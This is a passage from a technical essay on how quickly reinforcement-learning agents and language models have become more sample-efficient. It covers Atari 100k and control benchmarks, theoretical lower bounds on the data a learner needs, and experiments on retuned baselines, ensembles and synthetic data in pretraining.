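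Other researchers have reduced computation while keeping the score about the same. EfficientZero trained for about 8.5 hours on four graphics cards and some 512 processor cores. BBF takes about 10 hours on half of one card with a single processor core. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) builds on DIAMOND, which predicts future screens with the same kind of method that image generators use. JEDI instead predicts compressed latent states, and it trains in 38 hours on one graphics card, compared with 98 for DIAMOND. Its mean score is 1.450, almost the same as DIAMOND's 1.459.

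That comparison slightly favors JEDI, because Lim and colleagues report the better result from two batch sizes for each game. Still, if researchers increasingly pursue savings of this kind, the sample-efficiency record can stall without being near any limit.

### Has progress slowed?

The best IQM in the table rose from 0.183 to 1.020 between 2019 and 2021, but only to 1.045 over the next five years. Scores at a fixed budget are not enough on their own to confirm this apparent sharp slowdown.

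Working out how many training steps a higher score saves requires the training curve. A small rise in the final score saves few steps if the curve is still climbing steeply at 100,000 steps, but can save many if it has flattened. EASimulus raised the IQM by a tenth over Simulus, so it could need a tenth fewer steps to match Simulus's score, or only half as many.

The available learning curves show that recent agents learn faster than some of their contemporaries. Within 50,000 steps, BBF at a replay ratio of 2, even with sticky actions, passed the scores that several world-model agents, including an early DreamerV3, reached at 100,000. On the 26 games, the full BBF needs a fifth as many steps as SR-SPR, its direct predecessor from the same year, to reach an IQM of 1. A forecaster who followed only agents that don't plan would have recorded more than two doublings of sample efficiency within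 months. Across all agents there was no advance, because EfficientZero had already reached that score within the same 100,000 steps.

Human-level IQM, a score of 1, is the only fixed score that can be followed across the table. EfficientZero, BBF and EASimulus all end just above 1 after 100,000 steps, so none of them can have reached it far earlier unless its curve had nearly stopped rising. If the number of steps needed to reach it had kept halving every 11 months after EfficientZero, it would now be about 2,400, or less than three minutes of play, and none of these agents comes close to that. Progress at this score since 2021 has almost certainly been slower than the old trend, and EfficientZero V2 is the agent most likely to have made any.

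BBF still scores below the human reference on 14 of the 26 Atari games, some by a wide margin, so a slowdown there need not mean that the benchmark is nearly solved. On Private Eye, BBF scores 41 points, compared with 69,571 for the human. The IQM hardly reflects such games because their scores usually fall in the lowest quarter, which it discards.

The mean, by contrast, can depend heavily on one high score. EfficientZero's normalized score on Breakout is 14.3, which accounts for more than a quarter of its average over all 26 games. An agent could also improve on the hard games while its mean stayed the same, as JEDI seems to have done. Its largest relative gains over DIAMOND came on games where DIAMOND averaged about 6% of human performance. On a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, JEDI scores 0.377 and DIAMOND 0.319.

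Schwarzer and colleagues proposed a harder goal: matching Rainbow's final score on 55 games with sticky actions, using two hours of play per game. Agents haven't reached that score yet, so progress would be visible again. They also found that agents built for 100,000 steps don't always keep improving with more training. When they trained SPR and SR-SPR for a million steps, both stagnated, and SR-SPR's advantage disappeared.

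### Walker Walk in 2026

In 2020, reaching a score of 400 on Walker Walk took roughly 50,000 steps. At Dorner's rate of one halving every five months, this would have fallen by October 2026 to at most 0.4% of one attempt at walking, or between two and four steps, depending on whether the count starts in August 2020 or February 2021.

This can't be compared directly with the number of steps the newest agents need, because the main comparisons of 2026 report scores after a fixed number of steps and mostly use harder tasks. The last comparable scores, from 2022, suggest that reaching a score of 400 still took at least several thousand steps. Even if sample efficiency on the task has improved tenfold since 2020, an agent would need 5,000 steps today, more than a thousand times as many as the trend implies.

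Results on Walker Run, a related task in which the same simulated body has to run, also make it implausible that agents have caught up with the trend. Peng and colleagues give agents one million simulation steps (500,000 decisions of two steps each), and the best agent averages 785 out of 1,000. If agents could learn to walk from four steps, they would be unlikely to need a million to learn to run imperfectly.

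An agent can't complete a stride in four timesteps, let alone learn which movements make the body fall. It could succeed after so little experience only if it had already learned to control a very similar body elsewhere.

Control agents have nevertheless improved. On ten hard image-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Peng and colleagues report average scores of 285 for the 2020 method CURL, 486 for DrQ-v2, 606 for DreamerV3 and 724 for their own EADream. All four scores are for the same number of steps, so they show progress but can't be used to calculate a doubling time. The order of the methods is also uncertain, since Liu and colleagues report a higher average for DrQ-v2 than for DreamerV3 on 28 tasks, 510 against 463.

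In state-based control, a new agent can fail to reach an old target score. One of Dorner's targets was a score of 3,000 on Hopper. Liu and colleagues tested two strong agents on a newer version of Hopper, and their average scores at the end of training were 2,699 and 2,853. Based on these averages, both agents would be excluded from a comparison at 3,000, although they learn well on other tasks.

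### Rankings that reverse when data is scarce

Most Atari 100k papers claim an improvement over earlier methods, so a trend built from them depends on which methods the researchers chose for comparison. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that many chose badly because they assumed the algorithm with the best score after 200 million frames would also be the strongest after 100,000 steps.

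Korkmaz trained seven older algorithms in both settings. After 100,000 steps, the median human-normalized score of Dueling DQN, from 2016, was 0.230, and C51's was 0.094. After 200 million frames, C51 has the higher median in the Rainbow paper. Two successors of C51, QR-DQN and IQN, also scored well below Dueling DQN when data was scarce.

The explanation is that C51 and its successors have more to learn than Dueling DQN. They predict the distribution of rewards, which is more informative than Dueling DQN's averages but takes more data to get right. While an agent's estimates are poor, it can easily rank two actions in the wrong order.

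Korkmaz supports this with a theorem about a simpler setting, in which an algorithm estimates values as a weighted sum of d features. Regret is the total reward lost, compared with the best possible behaviour, over K episodes of learning. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is

d × √K + √d × I × K

where I measures the error that remains because the features cannot represent the true values exactly. The first term is the cost of learning d weights, and it grows slowly. The second is the cost of using an imperfect model, and it grows with every episode.

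Suppose a small model has d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives the small model a regret of about 4,200 and the large one about 10,100. After a million episodes, the small model's regret is about 326,000 and the large one's is about 110,000, so the large model does better only once there is enough data.

The theorem proves that such reversals exist, but not that they are common or that deep networks follow the same formula. Korkmaz concludes that performance with plentiful data carries no relevant information about performance with little data, a stronger claim than the theorem supports. BBF is a counterexample to any simple rule that small models perform better when data is scarce. Its network is much larger than DQN's, and it achieves one of the best scores at 100,000 steps, though only with its resets and other safeguards.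 Without suitable changes, SR-SPR gets worse as its network grows.

The practical result is harder to dismiss. DrQ's paper claimed an 82% improvement over DER, the tuned version of Rainbow. DrQ is built on Dueling DQN, but the paper didn't include Dueling DQN in the comparison. When Korkmaz ran Dueling DQN with DrQ's settings, DrQ's advantage over it was only 11%, and Dueling DQN did 15% better than a later reproduction of DrQ. Dueling DQN doesn't lead the other old algorithms on every measure, though. Double DQN and C51 have slightly higher mean scores.

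This is close to the check that Dorner recommended, and it confirms that early methods could learn from less data than their original papers suggested. This can greatly change an estimated doubling time. Suppose published results show six doublings in 66 months, but better settings alone would have made the first method eight times as sample-efficient. Three of the six doublings then came from settings, so the doubling time for algorithmic improvements is 22 months instead of 11. Whether to count the settings as progress depends on the forecast. Someone forecasting how much data the best available agent will need should include them, but shouldn't expect the same gain again.

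The selection of games creates a similar bias. According to Korkmaz, the benchmark's creators chose games on which their own method or Rainbow had done well, so rates measured on those 26 games may be higher than on Atari as a whole. The 9-month and 11-month estimates for matching DQN are consistent with this, but the agents they are based on appeared at different times, so the difference could equally reflect the later date of BBF's test.

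An omitted baseline can explain only part of the recorded gains. Dueling DQN's median of 0.230 is higher than DER's 0.189, which makes the gains claimed around 2020 look smaller. But 0.230 is still far below the 1.116 that EfficientZero reached a year later with the same number of steps.

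## What theory says about the least data a learner can need

For very simple learning problems, probability theory directly gives the minimum number of samples needed. One example is telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. A learner receives one of the two coins, flips it n times and must say which it is, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever coin it has.

The order of the flips carries no information, so the learner can do no better than count heads. The share of heads averages 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.6 for the biased one, but after n flips it varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. After 25 flips the standard deviation is 0.1, as large as the difference between the coins, and a learner that picks the coin whose average is closer to the observed share is wrong about 31% of the time.

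Let g be the gap between the two chances of heads. The cut-off between the two answers lies g/2 from each coin's expected share. On a bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the learner needs

g/2 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n, or n ≈ 2.7/g²

For the 60% coin, the gap g is 0.1 and the learner needs about 270 flips. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, g is ten times smaller, at 0.01, and the learner needs a hundred times as many flips, about 27,000.

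*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this argument. Suppose the two coins' chances of heads are p and p + α. If N × α² / (p(1 − p)) is 0.9 or less after N flips, every decision rule has at least a 10% chance of error on one of the coins. For the 60% coin, this condition holds for up to 22 flips. The best rule has an error rate of about 32% after 22 flips, so the 10% bound is correct but loose. Proofs of this kind usually show how the amount of data needed grows with the difficulty of the problem, but are much less exact about the amount itself.

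The amount of data a learner needs grows in proportion to the number of options. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), finding one of K slot machines whose average payout is within ε of the best takes on the order of K/ε² × log(1/δ) pulls, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Improving precision takes many more pulls than improving reliability. Cutting δ by a factor of 20, from 5% to 0.25%, doubles the number of pulls, while cutting ε by the same factor multiplies it by 400.

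### From coins to reinforcement learning

RL theorists have proved their sharpest limits for tabular problems, in which the learner can list every situation and action in a table. The symbols are:

- S, the number of states (situations);
- A, the number of actions available in each state;
- γ, the discount factor, which makes rewards count over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps;
- ε, how far the learner's result may fall short of the best possible;
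- δ, the allowed chance of missing that target.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ).

The easiest way to collect data is from a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state. One such draw is one sample. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that on the hardest problems every algorithm needs on the order of

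SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, multiplied by a logarithm of SA/δ, to estimate the value of every action to within ε. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that is within ε of the best.

The hard problems in these proofs amount to distinguishing two coins with slightly different biases. In one of them, a state gives a reward of 1 for every step the learner remains there. At each step the learner stays with probability p, and otherwise moves permanently to a state that gives no reward. The value of the first state is 1/(1 − γp). In Chen and colleagues' version, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the learner must distinguish a p of about 0.99663 from one of about 0.99700. These probabilities are hard to tell apart, but they give values of about 75 and 77, so a learner that confuses them cannot estimate the value to within 1.

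The test also explains the cube in the formula. Over a long horizon, the effect of a tiny difference in p accumulates over many steps, so the difference the learner must detect shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)²ε. The variance of each draw shrinks too, but only in proportion to 1 − γ. The number of draws needed is roughly the variance divided by the square of the difference, or 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). The learner has to run this test for each of the SA combinations of state and action, because in the hard problems the draws from one combination give no information about the others.

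Model-based Q-value iteration, an old and simple algorithm, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every combination equally often, estimates the probability of each next state from the observed frequencies, and computes the best policy as if those estimates were exact. Before 2012, the best guarantee for this algorithm contained 1/(1 − γ)⁴, while the best lower bound contained 1/(1 − γ)², a 10,000-fold gap at γ = 0.99. Azar and colleagues closed the gap by improving both proofs. They did not change the algorithm, so a better guarantee does not necessarily mean that algorithms have become more sample-efficient.

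Later work, which Chen and colleagues review, extended the match to every meaningful level of ε. So for tabular problems with a simulator, no new algorithm can reduce the order of the worst-case sample requirement, though one could save samples on easier problems, or by a constant or logarithmic factor. Standard forms of Q-learning, the method DQN is based on, need more samples than the limit in some cases.

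Most learners can't jump to any state they choose. They start each episode at the beginning and have to reach other states by playing. For episodes of H steps, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved a lower bound of order

H³SA/ε² × log(1/δ)

This bound is on the number of episodes, so the number of steps is H times larger, of order H⁴SA/ε². It applies when the odds can change from one step of the episode to the next, so the learner must study each step separately. If the odds stay the same, the H³ in the episode bound becomes H².

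In their hard problems, the learner chooses how long to wait, follows a branching path and takes a final action. Every combination leads to a rewarding state with probability one half, except one, which has slightly better odds. The learner is therefore looking for one biased coin among roughly HSA. The exploration algorithm BPI-UCBVI matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. According to Chen and colleagues, the requirement with a simulator and changing odds is also of order H⁴SA/ε². Having to reach states by playing therefore doesn't change the order of the worst-case requirement.

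### Four billion samples

Consider a problem with 1,000 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The total discounted reward can be at most 100, so the result may fall short of the best by 1% of that maximum. The simulator formula gives

1,000 × 4 / (0.01³ × 1²) = 4 billion samples

This is 40,000 times the 100,000 steps that Atari 100k allows.

However, the formula leaves out constants, which make a large difference. The constants in Chen and colleagues' proof give a lower bound of about 7 million samples. With fewer samples, spread evenly over all combinations, an algorithm has at least a 25% chance of missing the target on some problem of this size. For the same 25% chance of failure and an ε just below 1, Azar and colleagues' guarantee for model-based Q-value iteration requires about 3.3 trillion samples. The proofs therefore leave the minimum uncertain by a factor of nearly 500,000.

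A direct calculation suggests that the true requirement is closer to the middle. Distinguishing a p of 0.99663 from one of 0.99700 with 5% error takes about 260,000 draws, so running that test for 4,000 combinations takes about a billion draws. The 4 billion figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the difficulty of the hardest problems, but it isn't a proven minimum.

The episodic bound is also far above the Atari budget. With H = 100, a 5% chance of failure, and Darwiche Domingues and colleagues' constant of 1/3,456, it comes to about 3.5 million episodes, or 350 million steps.

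### Why Atari agents need fewer

Atari games have far more than 1,000 states, yet agents such as BBF learn many of them from 100,000 steps. This doesn't contradict the bounds, because a lower bound applies to a whole class of problems. It means that for every algorithm, at least one problem in the class takes that many samples, though others may take far fewer. For any single problem the minimum is zero, because a programmer who knows the solution can write it into the program.

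The tabular bounds cover every possible table of odds and rewards, including those in which nothing learned in one state helps in another. But in Breakout, the ball bounces off the left wall just as it does off the right, and an agent that recognizes this can apply one observation to thousands of states.

A learner also needs much less data when a problem involves no chance, because one try is enough to show what an action does in a given state. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites a guarantee that an algorithm called R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps on such problems, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and T is the length of an episode. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100-step episodes, this is 400,000 steps. Atari games involve no chance once they have started, unless researchers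 add randomness such as sticky actions.

Determinism alone doesn't explain the Atari results, because the games have too many states. Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 deterministic benchmark tasks, 67 of them from Atari, shortening some episodes to keep the lists manageable. The largest tasks had tens of millions of states. With 10 million states, the R-MAX guarantee is back up to 4 billion steps.

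They then asked which tasks PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, could solve perfectly within 5 million steps. Earlier theoretical bounds predicted this poorly. A better predictor was a simple property of the task, whether an agent can play perfectly by always choosing the action with the best average result when every later action is random. This is true of 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 80 of them and only 15 of the other 51.

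An agent facing such a task has no need to visit every state or plan far ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each point in the episode, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, finishes the episode m times with random moves after each sequence, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average. This takes at most

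T² × m × A^k

steps in total. With T = 100, m = 5, A = 4 and k = 1, the total is 200,000 steps, however many states the task has. GORP found a perfect policy in fewer steps than DQN did in more than half of the tasks.

The effective horizon combines k and m into one measure of a task's difficulty. It predicted the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed better than the earlier bounds did. But it describes how much experience learners like GORP need, and GORP does not use similarities between screens. A learner that does could need less, so the effective horizon isn't a floor. The 155 tasks were also short (10 to 200 steps) and involved no chance. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to tasks that do.

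### How much a reward can teach

Counting the information that a learner receives is another way to find a floor. If its only feedback is success or failure, and success has probability p, then one result carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that H(p) peaks at 1 bit when half of all attempts succeed, and is 0.54 bits when one attempt in eight succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. Nearly every attempt then fails, and an expected failure teaches the learner very little.

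Suppose a learner has to pick the right answer from a million equally likely ones. This takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits of information. If every attempt supplied a full bit, 20 attempts could be enough. No method can reliably find the answer in fewer than about 250 attempts if the success rate stays at 1%. An agent that almost always fails at first therefore learns slowly, and can learn faster once it succeeds about half the time.

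The formula gives the most information a learner could get from a result, and much of that may be irrelevant. In the opening example, a coin flip carries almost a full bit because the learner can hardly predict it. Almost all of that bit is noise, and only about 0.007 bits help the learner work out which coin it has.

More frequent rewards raise the limit on how much information an episode can supply. A 100-step episode with one success-or-failure verdict at the end supplies at most 1 bit, while a verdict after every ten steps could supply 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyses this kind of feedback. When working out the rewards is the main difficulty, dividing the episode into more segments lowers the proven upper bound on how much reward the agent loses while learning.

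Scarce feedback can greatly increase the number of attempts a learner needs. Suppose a combination lock opens only after the right sequence of 20 moves, with four options for each move. There are 4^20 possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. A learner who finds out only whether the lock has opened needs about 550 billion attempts for an even chance of success. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this exponential growth with the number of moves is the worst case for deterministic problems.

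The learner can avoid needing so many tries in several ways. If the lock clicks after every correct move, the learner can find the moves one at a time, in at most 80 tries. The click is an observation, and RL agents usually receive many observations for every reward. EfficientZero's self-supervised objective uses these observations. The limit per reward applies in full only when the learner sees nothing but the reward, as in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026), where an agent learns the total reward of each episode but not which states it passed through.

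A demonstration helps even more. Each correct move is one of four options, which provides 2 bits, so watching somebody open the lock once provides all 40. Prior knowledge can also help before the first attempt. If the learner knows the combination uses only two of the four moves, about a million sequences remain instead of a trillion.

Observations help less in the hard problems of Azar and colleagues. The learner sees every state it reaches, but those observations are mostly noise, so it still needs a huge number of samples.

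### What the floor depends on

The minimum number of samples needed to learn Breakout depends on the score required and on what the learner already knows.

The floor depends on the required performance, which is set by ε. In the example with 1,000 states, raising ε from 1 to 2 reduces the formula's 4 billion samples to 1 billion. With an ε of 100, the floor is zero, since every policy is within 100 of the best. So when a forecaster switches to a more demanding target score, the floor usually rises.

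*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* makes the role of prior knowledge precise. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner is willing to consider. With a simulator, the worst-case number of samples is at least on the order of

C(Π)/ε² × log(1/δ)

where C(Π) reflects how many combinations of state and action the policies in Π can reach at a single point in an episode. A learner that has already ruled out most policies has a smaller C(Π) and a lower floor. But the target is then only the best policy left in Π. If the learner has ruled out all the good ones, no amount of data will make up for it.

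Pre-training, or training on broad data before the task of interest, can supply this kind of knowledge. It lowers the number of samples needed for the task, although the total including the earlier data may rise. The effective horizon can reflect such knowledge because it depends on how the learner behaves at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to predict how much PPO would gain from starting with a policy learned from human play or from a similar task. None of the earlier bounds they compared could predict this, since none depended on both the rewards and the initial policy.

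Pre-training cannot remove noise. The learner in the coin example already knows exactly how often each of the two coins lands heads, but it still needs 270 flips because it cannot know in advance which coin it will receive. Text also has some unpredictability that no amount of training data removes.

Facts specific to the task also remain to be learned. A warehouse robot can learn beforehand how to grip a box, but not where a particular warehouse keeps its boxes or how worn its own motors are. If prior knowledge leaves M equally likely possibilities, the robot has to obtain log₂ M bits to identify the right one, by trying things out, looking around or asking. A single look at a map might be enough, but a noisy measurement might have to be repeated thousands of times.

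### How a floor hides in a trend

The formula introduced for Walker Walk, an exponential with a floor, also shows how late a slowdown becomes visible. Suppose the number of frames needed for a certain score starts at S0 = 200 million and approaches a floor F of 100,000, while the part above the floor halves every T = 11 months:

S(t) = F + (S0 − F) × 2^(−t/T)

The table compares this with an exponential that has no floor. The last column gives the doubling time of sample efficiency at that moment, assuming no measurement error.

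| Halvings (time elapsed) | Frames needed without a floor | Frames needed with a floor | Ratio | Current doubling time with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (5.5 years) | 3.13 million | 3.22 million | 1.03 | 11.4 months |
| 9 (8.3 years) | 391,000 | 490,000 | 1.26 | 13.8 months |
| 11 (10.1 years) | 98,000 | 198,000 | 2.02 | 22.3 months |
| 15 (13.8 years) | 6,100 | 106,000 | 17 | 191 months |

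After six halvings, the data requirement is only 3% higher than it would be without the floor, which delays each new record by about two weeks. That effect is too small to detect in any collection of published training curves.

Even nine halvings, about as many as separate DQN from EfficientZero, would not settle the question, because the doubling time would have risen only from 11 months to 13.8, and estimates from the later Atari agents already range from 9 to 16. By the time the curves differ by a factor of two, progress has slowed to half its original speed, and it almost stops over the next four halvings. A forecaster would have seen ten years of nearly straight data and had very little warning of the slowdown.

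The minimum amount of data needed to reach a given performance can't be higher than the amount a system has already used to reach it. EfficientZero and BBF approximately match DQN with 400,000 frames, so the minimum for roughly that performance is at most about 400,000. If the minimum is 100,000 frames, at most two more halvings are possible, which would take less than two years at the old rate. If it is 1,000, almost nine are possible, which would take about eight years.

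The minimum amount of data can also fall if the learner starts with relevant knowledge. Most Atari agents start with randomly initialized networks and no knowledge of games. If their progress flattened out, that would mark a limit only for learners that start from nothing. An agent with relevant pre-training might still need far fewer frames, and the record number of frames would then start to fall again.

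To estimate the least data a learner needs, a forecaster has to look at the task. Suppose a robot has to find out by trial which of two grips works better on a new product, and one succeeds 92% of the time and the other 90%. If it tries both equally often, it needs about 1,100 attempts with each to have a 95% chance of choosing correctly. If the success rates are 90% and 80%, it needs only about 70 attempts with each. Better algorithms for processing the results would hardly change these numbers, but a sensor that showed why each grip failed might.

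## Experiments in which learning from less data was the goal

Few researchers tried to improve sample efficiency during the period Dorner measured, but those who did made large gains quickly, often just by changing the settings of existing algorithms.

### Retuning Rainbow

In 2019 a program called SimPLe seemed to show that agents learn Atari games from little data much better if they build a model of the game. SimPLe learned to predict the game's screens and practised on those predictions. After about 100,000 agent steps, its median human-normalized score on 26 games was 10.2%, compared with 2.3% for Rainbow. SimPLe's developers reported tuning Rainbow to learn from little data.

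Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, doubted that SimPLe won because of its learned model. If an agent uses a model only from situations it has already been in, even a perfect model reproduces steps that an agent like Rainbow already has in its memory. An imperfect model used this way should therefore be no better than replaying the memory. SimPLe may have won simply because it practised more, on 15.2 million imagined steps.

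To test this, van Hasselt and colleagues changed three of Rainbow's settings. The agent updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, summed the rewards from 20 successive steps instead of 3, and started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. This agent is DER, the tuned Rainbow in the Atari 100k table above. It matched SimPLe's final score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000, when it had replayed only 3.2 million steps. They had not tuned it exhaustively and expected further tuning to help.

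Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, raised the number of updates further, to eight per step, which is 32 times Rainbow's usual rate and worked best of the values tried. The median after 100,000 steps was 20.4%, twice SimPLe's, though each agent scored higher on 13 of the 26 games. Training took less than a day, compared with more than three weeks for SimPLe. Judging by Kielak's scores for individual games, ordinary Rainbow needed between one and two million steps to reach the same median. Retuning therefore made it roughly 10 to 20 times as sample-efficient, in line with Dorner's summary.

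Kielak concluded that the extra updates, not the new methods, explained most of the recent gains in data efficiency. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the retuned agent also explored randomly for a shorter time and refreshed its training targets more often. The full 32-fold increase may not have been necessary. DER made an eighth as many updates, and its median in the Atari 100k table is 18.9%. The comparison is rough, because the two medians use different human reference scores and the agents differ in other settings, but it suggests that updates beyond DER's number improved the score little.

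Dorner inferred that incentives for sample efficiency can have a large effect, and thought other algorithms that learn from stored steps could probably gain as much. The algorithms that set the 2019 records for very small amounts of data were essentially Rainbow with new settings, so Dorner thought the records reflected renewed attention to scarce data more than new ideas. Dorner still expected the gains from tuning to run out.

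These results also show how a doubling time can mislead. Anyone could have changed those settings on the day Rainbow came out, so the about 20 months between Rainbow and DER measure how long it took for somebody to try. Yet a gain of 10 to 20 times is 3.3 to 4.3 doublings, which over 20 months would suggest that efficiency doubles every five or six months.

### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computation

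Language-model developers have a stronger reason to use data efficiently, because they may run out of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold. They asked how good a model can become if its training data is fixed and computation is unlimited.

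They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model would have a loss of 3.75 if it always spread its probability evenly over e^3.75, or about 43, tokens, including the correct one.

The standard ways of using more computation soon stopped helping. These are training for more epochs, which are full passes through the same text, and giving the model more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both help at first, but eventually the model overfits, learning its training text at the expense of predicting new text. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

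Kim and colleagues then changed the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages overfitting. Developers commonly leave it at 0.1, a value inherited from a 2020 paper. The best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned together, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

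0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows the first term vanishes, so 3.43 is the asymptote, the predicted loss of an infinitely large model trained in this way.

Kim and colleagues achieved a lower loss still with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. For models with 300 million parameters, the asymptote of the loss as the number of models grows was 3.34, below that of a single infinitely large model. The asymptote fell to 3.27 when each model trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. These settings make each model overfit more, but averaging seems to offset much of this overfitting, perhaps because the models pick up different features of the text. The predicted loss for infinitely many infinitely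 large models was 3.17.

| Recipe | Predicted best loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens | Data-efficiency multiplier | Multiplier for the best model actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| High weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 31 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| High weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 24 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The last column is the safer guide, because nobody can train an infinite ensemble. The best ensemble actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. If they followed the paper's usual settings, each made 16 passes through the text, and training all five took about 11,000 times as much computation as training one model on 200 million tokens under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. MeanQ-BBF also used extra computation to learn from less data on Atari, but far less of it.

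Much of this computation is needed only during training. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. This distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. The best ensemble also beat the best standard model by an average of 9% on three benchmarks of question answering and commonsense reasoning. The researchers looked at these benchmarks only after choosing their training recipes, so they could not have tuned the recipes to them.

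### From a lower loss to a multiplier

A data-efficiency multiplier is how many times more data a reference recipe would need to match the new recipe's loss. Researchers usually estimate that amount of data instead of measuring it directly. They train models with the reference recipe on several amounts of data, fit a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from the amount of data), and solve it for the amount that would give the new recipe's loss.

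Kim and colleagues trained the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted

L(D) = E + B/D^β

where D is the number of tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β describe how quickly the rest falls. If a new recipe reaches a loss L, the standard recipe would need

D′ = (B/(L − E))^(1/β)

tokens to match it, and the multiplier is D′/D. The constant B cancels if one compares two losses on the same curve:

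multiplier = ((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/β)

In the paper's fitted laws, E is between 1.89 and 1.96 and β is between 0.23 and 0.24. With the midpoints, 1.925 and 0.235, lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 gives a multiplier of (1.825/1.245)^4.26, or about 5.1, and lowering it from 3.75 to 3.43 gives about 2.3. Both are close to the published multipliers.

The exponent 1/β is more than 4, so it magnifies small differences in loss. The estimated asymptote for a single model varied by up to 0.02 between three repeated runs, and a change of that size would move the larger multiplier from 5.17 to about 4.8 or 5.5. But the calculation does not extrapolate the standard recipe very far, because a multiplier of 5.17 corresponds to about a billion tokens, which is within the tested range.

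The three recipes' fitted values of β are nearly the same. If their true values of E and β are equal, the multiplier is (B_old/B_new)^(1/β) at every amount of data, which is why Kim and colleagues expect the advantage to persist. But each law was fitted to four points, and two of the three use estimated asymptotes. The largest experiments used 1.6 billion tokens, while the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. A difference between the exponents that is too small to notice over an eightfold range of data could change the multiplier a great deal over a further ten-thousandfold increase.

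### Seventeen times less data for mathematics

The largest multiplier in the 2025 paper comes from continued pre-training, in which developers take a finished general model and train it further on one subject. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. They compared it with the same model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with an earlier paper's settings, and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

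| Training | Mathematical tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Earlier paper's settings | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and repeated data | 4 billion | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight | 4 billion | 40.6% |
| Earlier paper's settings | 73 billion | 39.2% |

The ensemble beat the model that had seen all the data, and the paper gives the improvement as 17.5 times. (The rounded token counts, 73 and 4, give 18.25.)

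This multiplier isn't directly comparable to 5.17, because it compares two amounts of data without using a scaling law, and its baseline had fewer advantages. Just over half of the improvement at 4 billion tokens came before any ensembling, mostly from smaller batches. The 73-billion-token model was trained without those smaller batches, which might have improved it too and made it harder to match.

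Weight decay helped greatly in the main experiments but not here. This fits Dorner's warning that good settings often don't transfer, although repetition and ensembling did. Like most sample counts, the figure of 4 billion tokens excludes Llama's earlier training data.

### Megadocs and replayed text

When the text runs out, developers can also have another model write more. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started with 200 million tokens of web text, this time training models with 300 million parameters. An existing model with 8 billion parameters rewrote every document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. Adding these versions to the originals lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.48. Beyond that point, more rewriting seemed to bring little further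 improvement.

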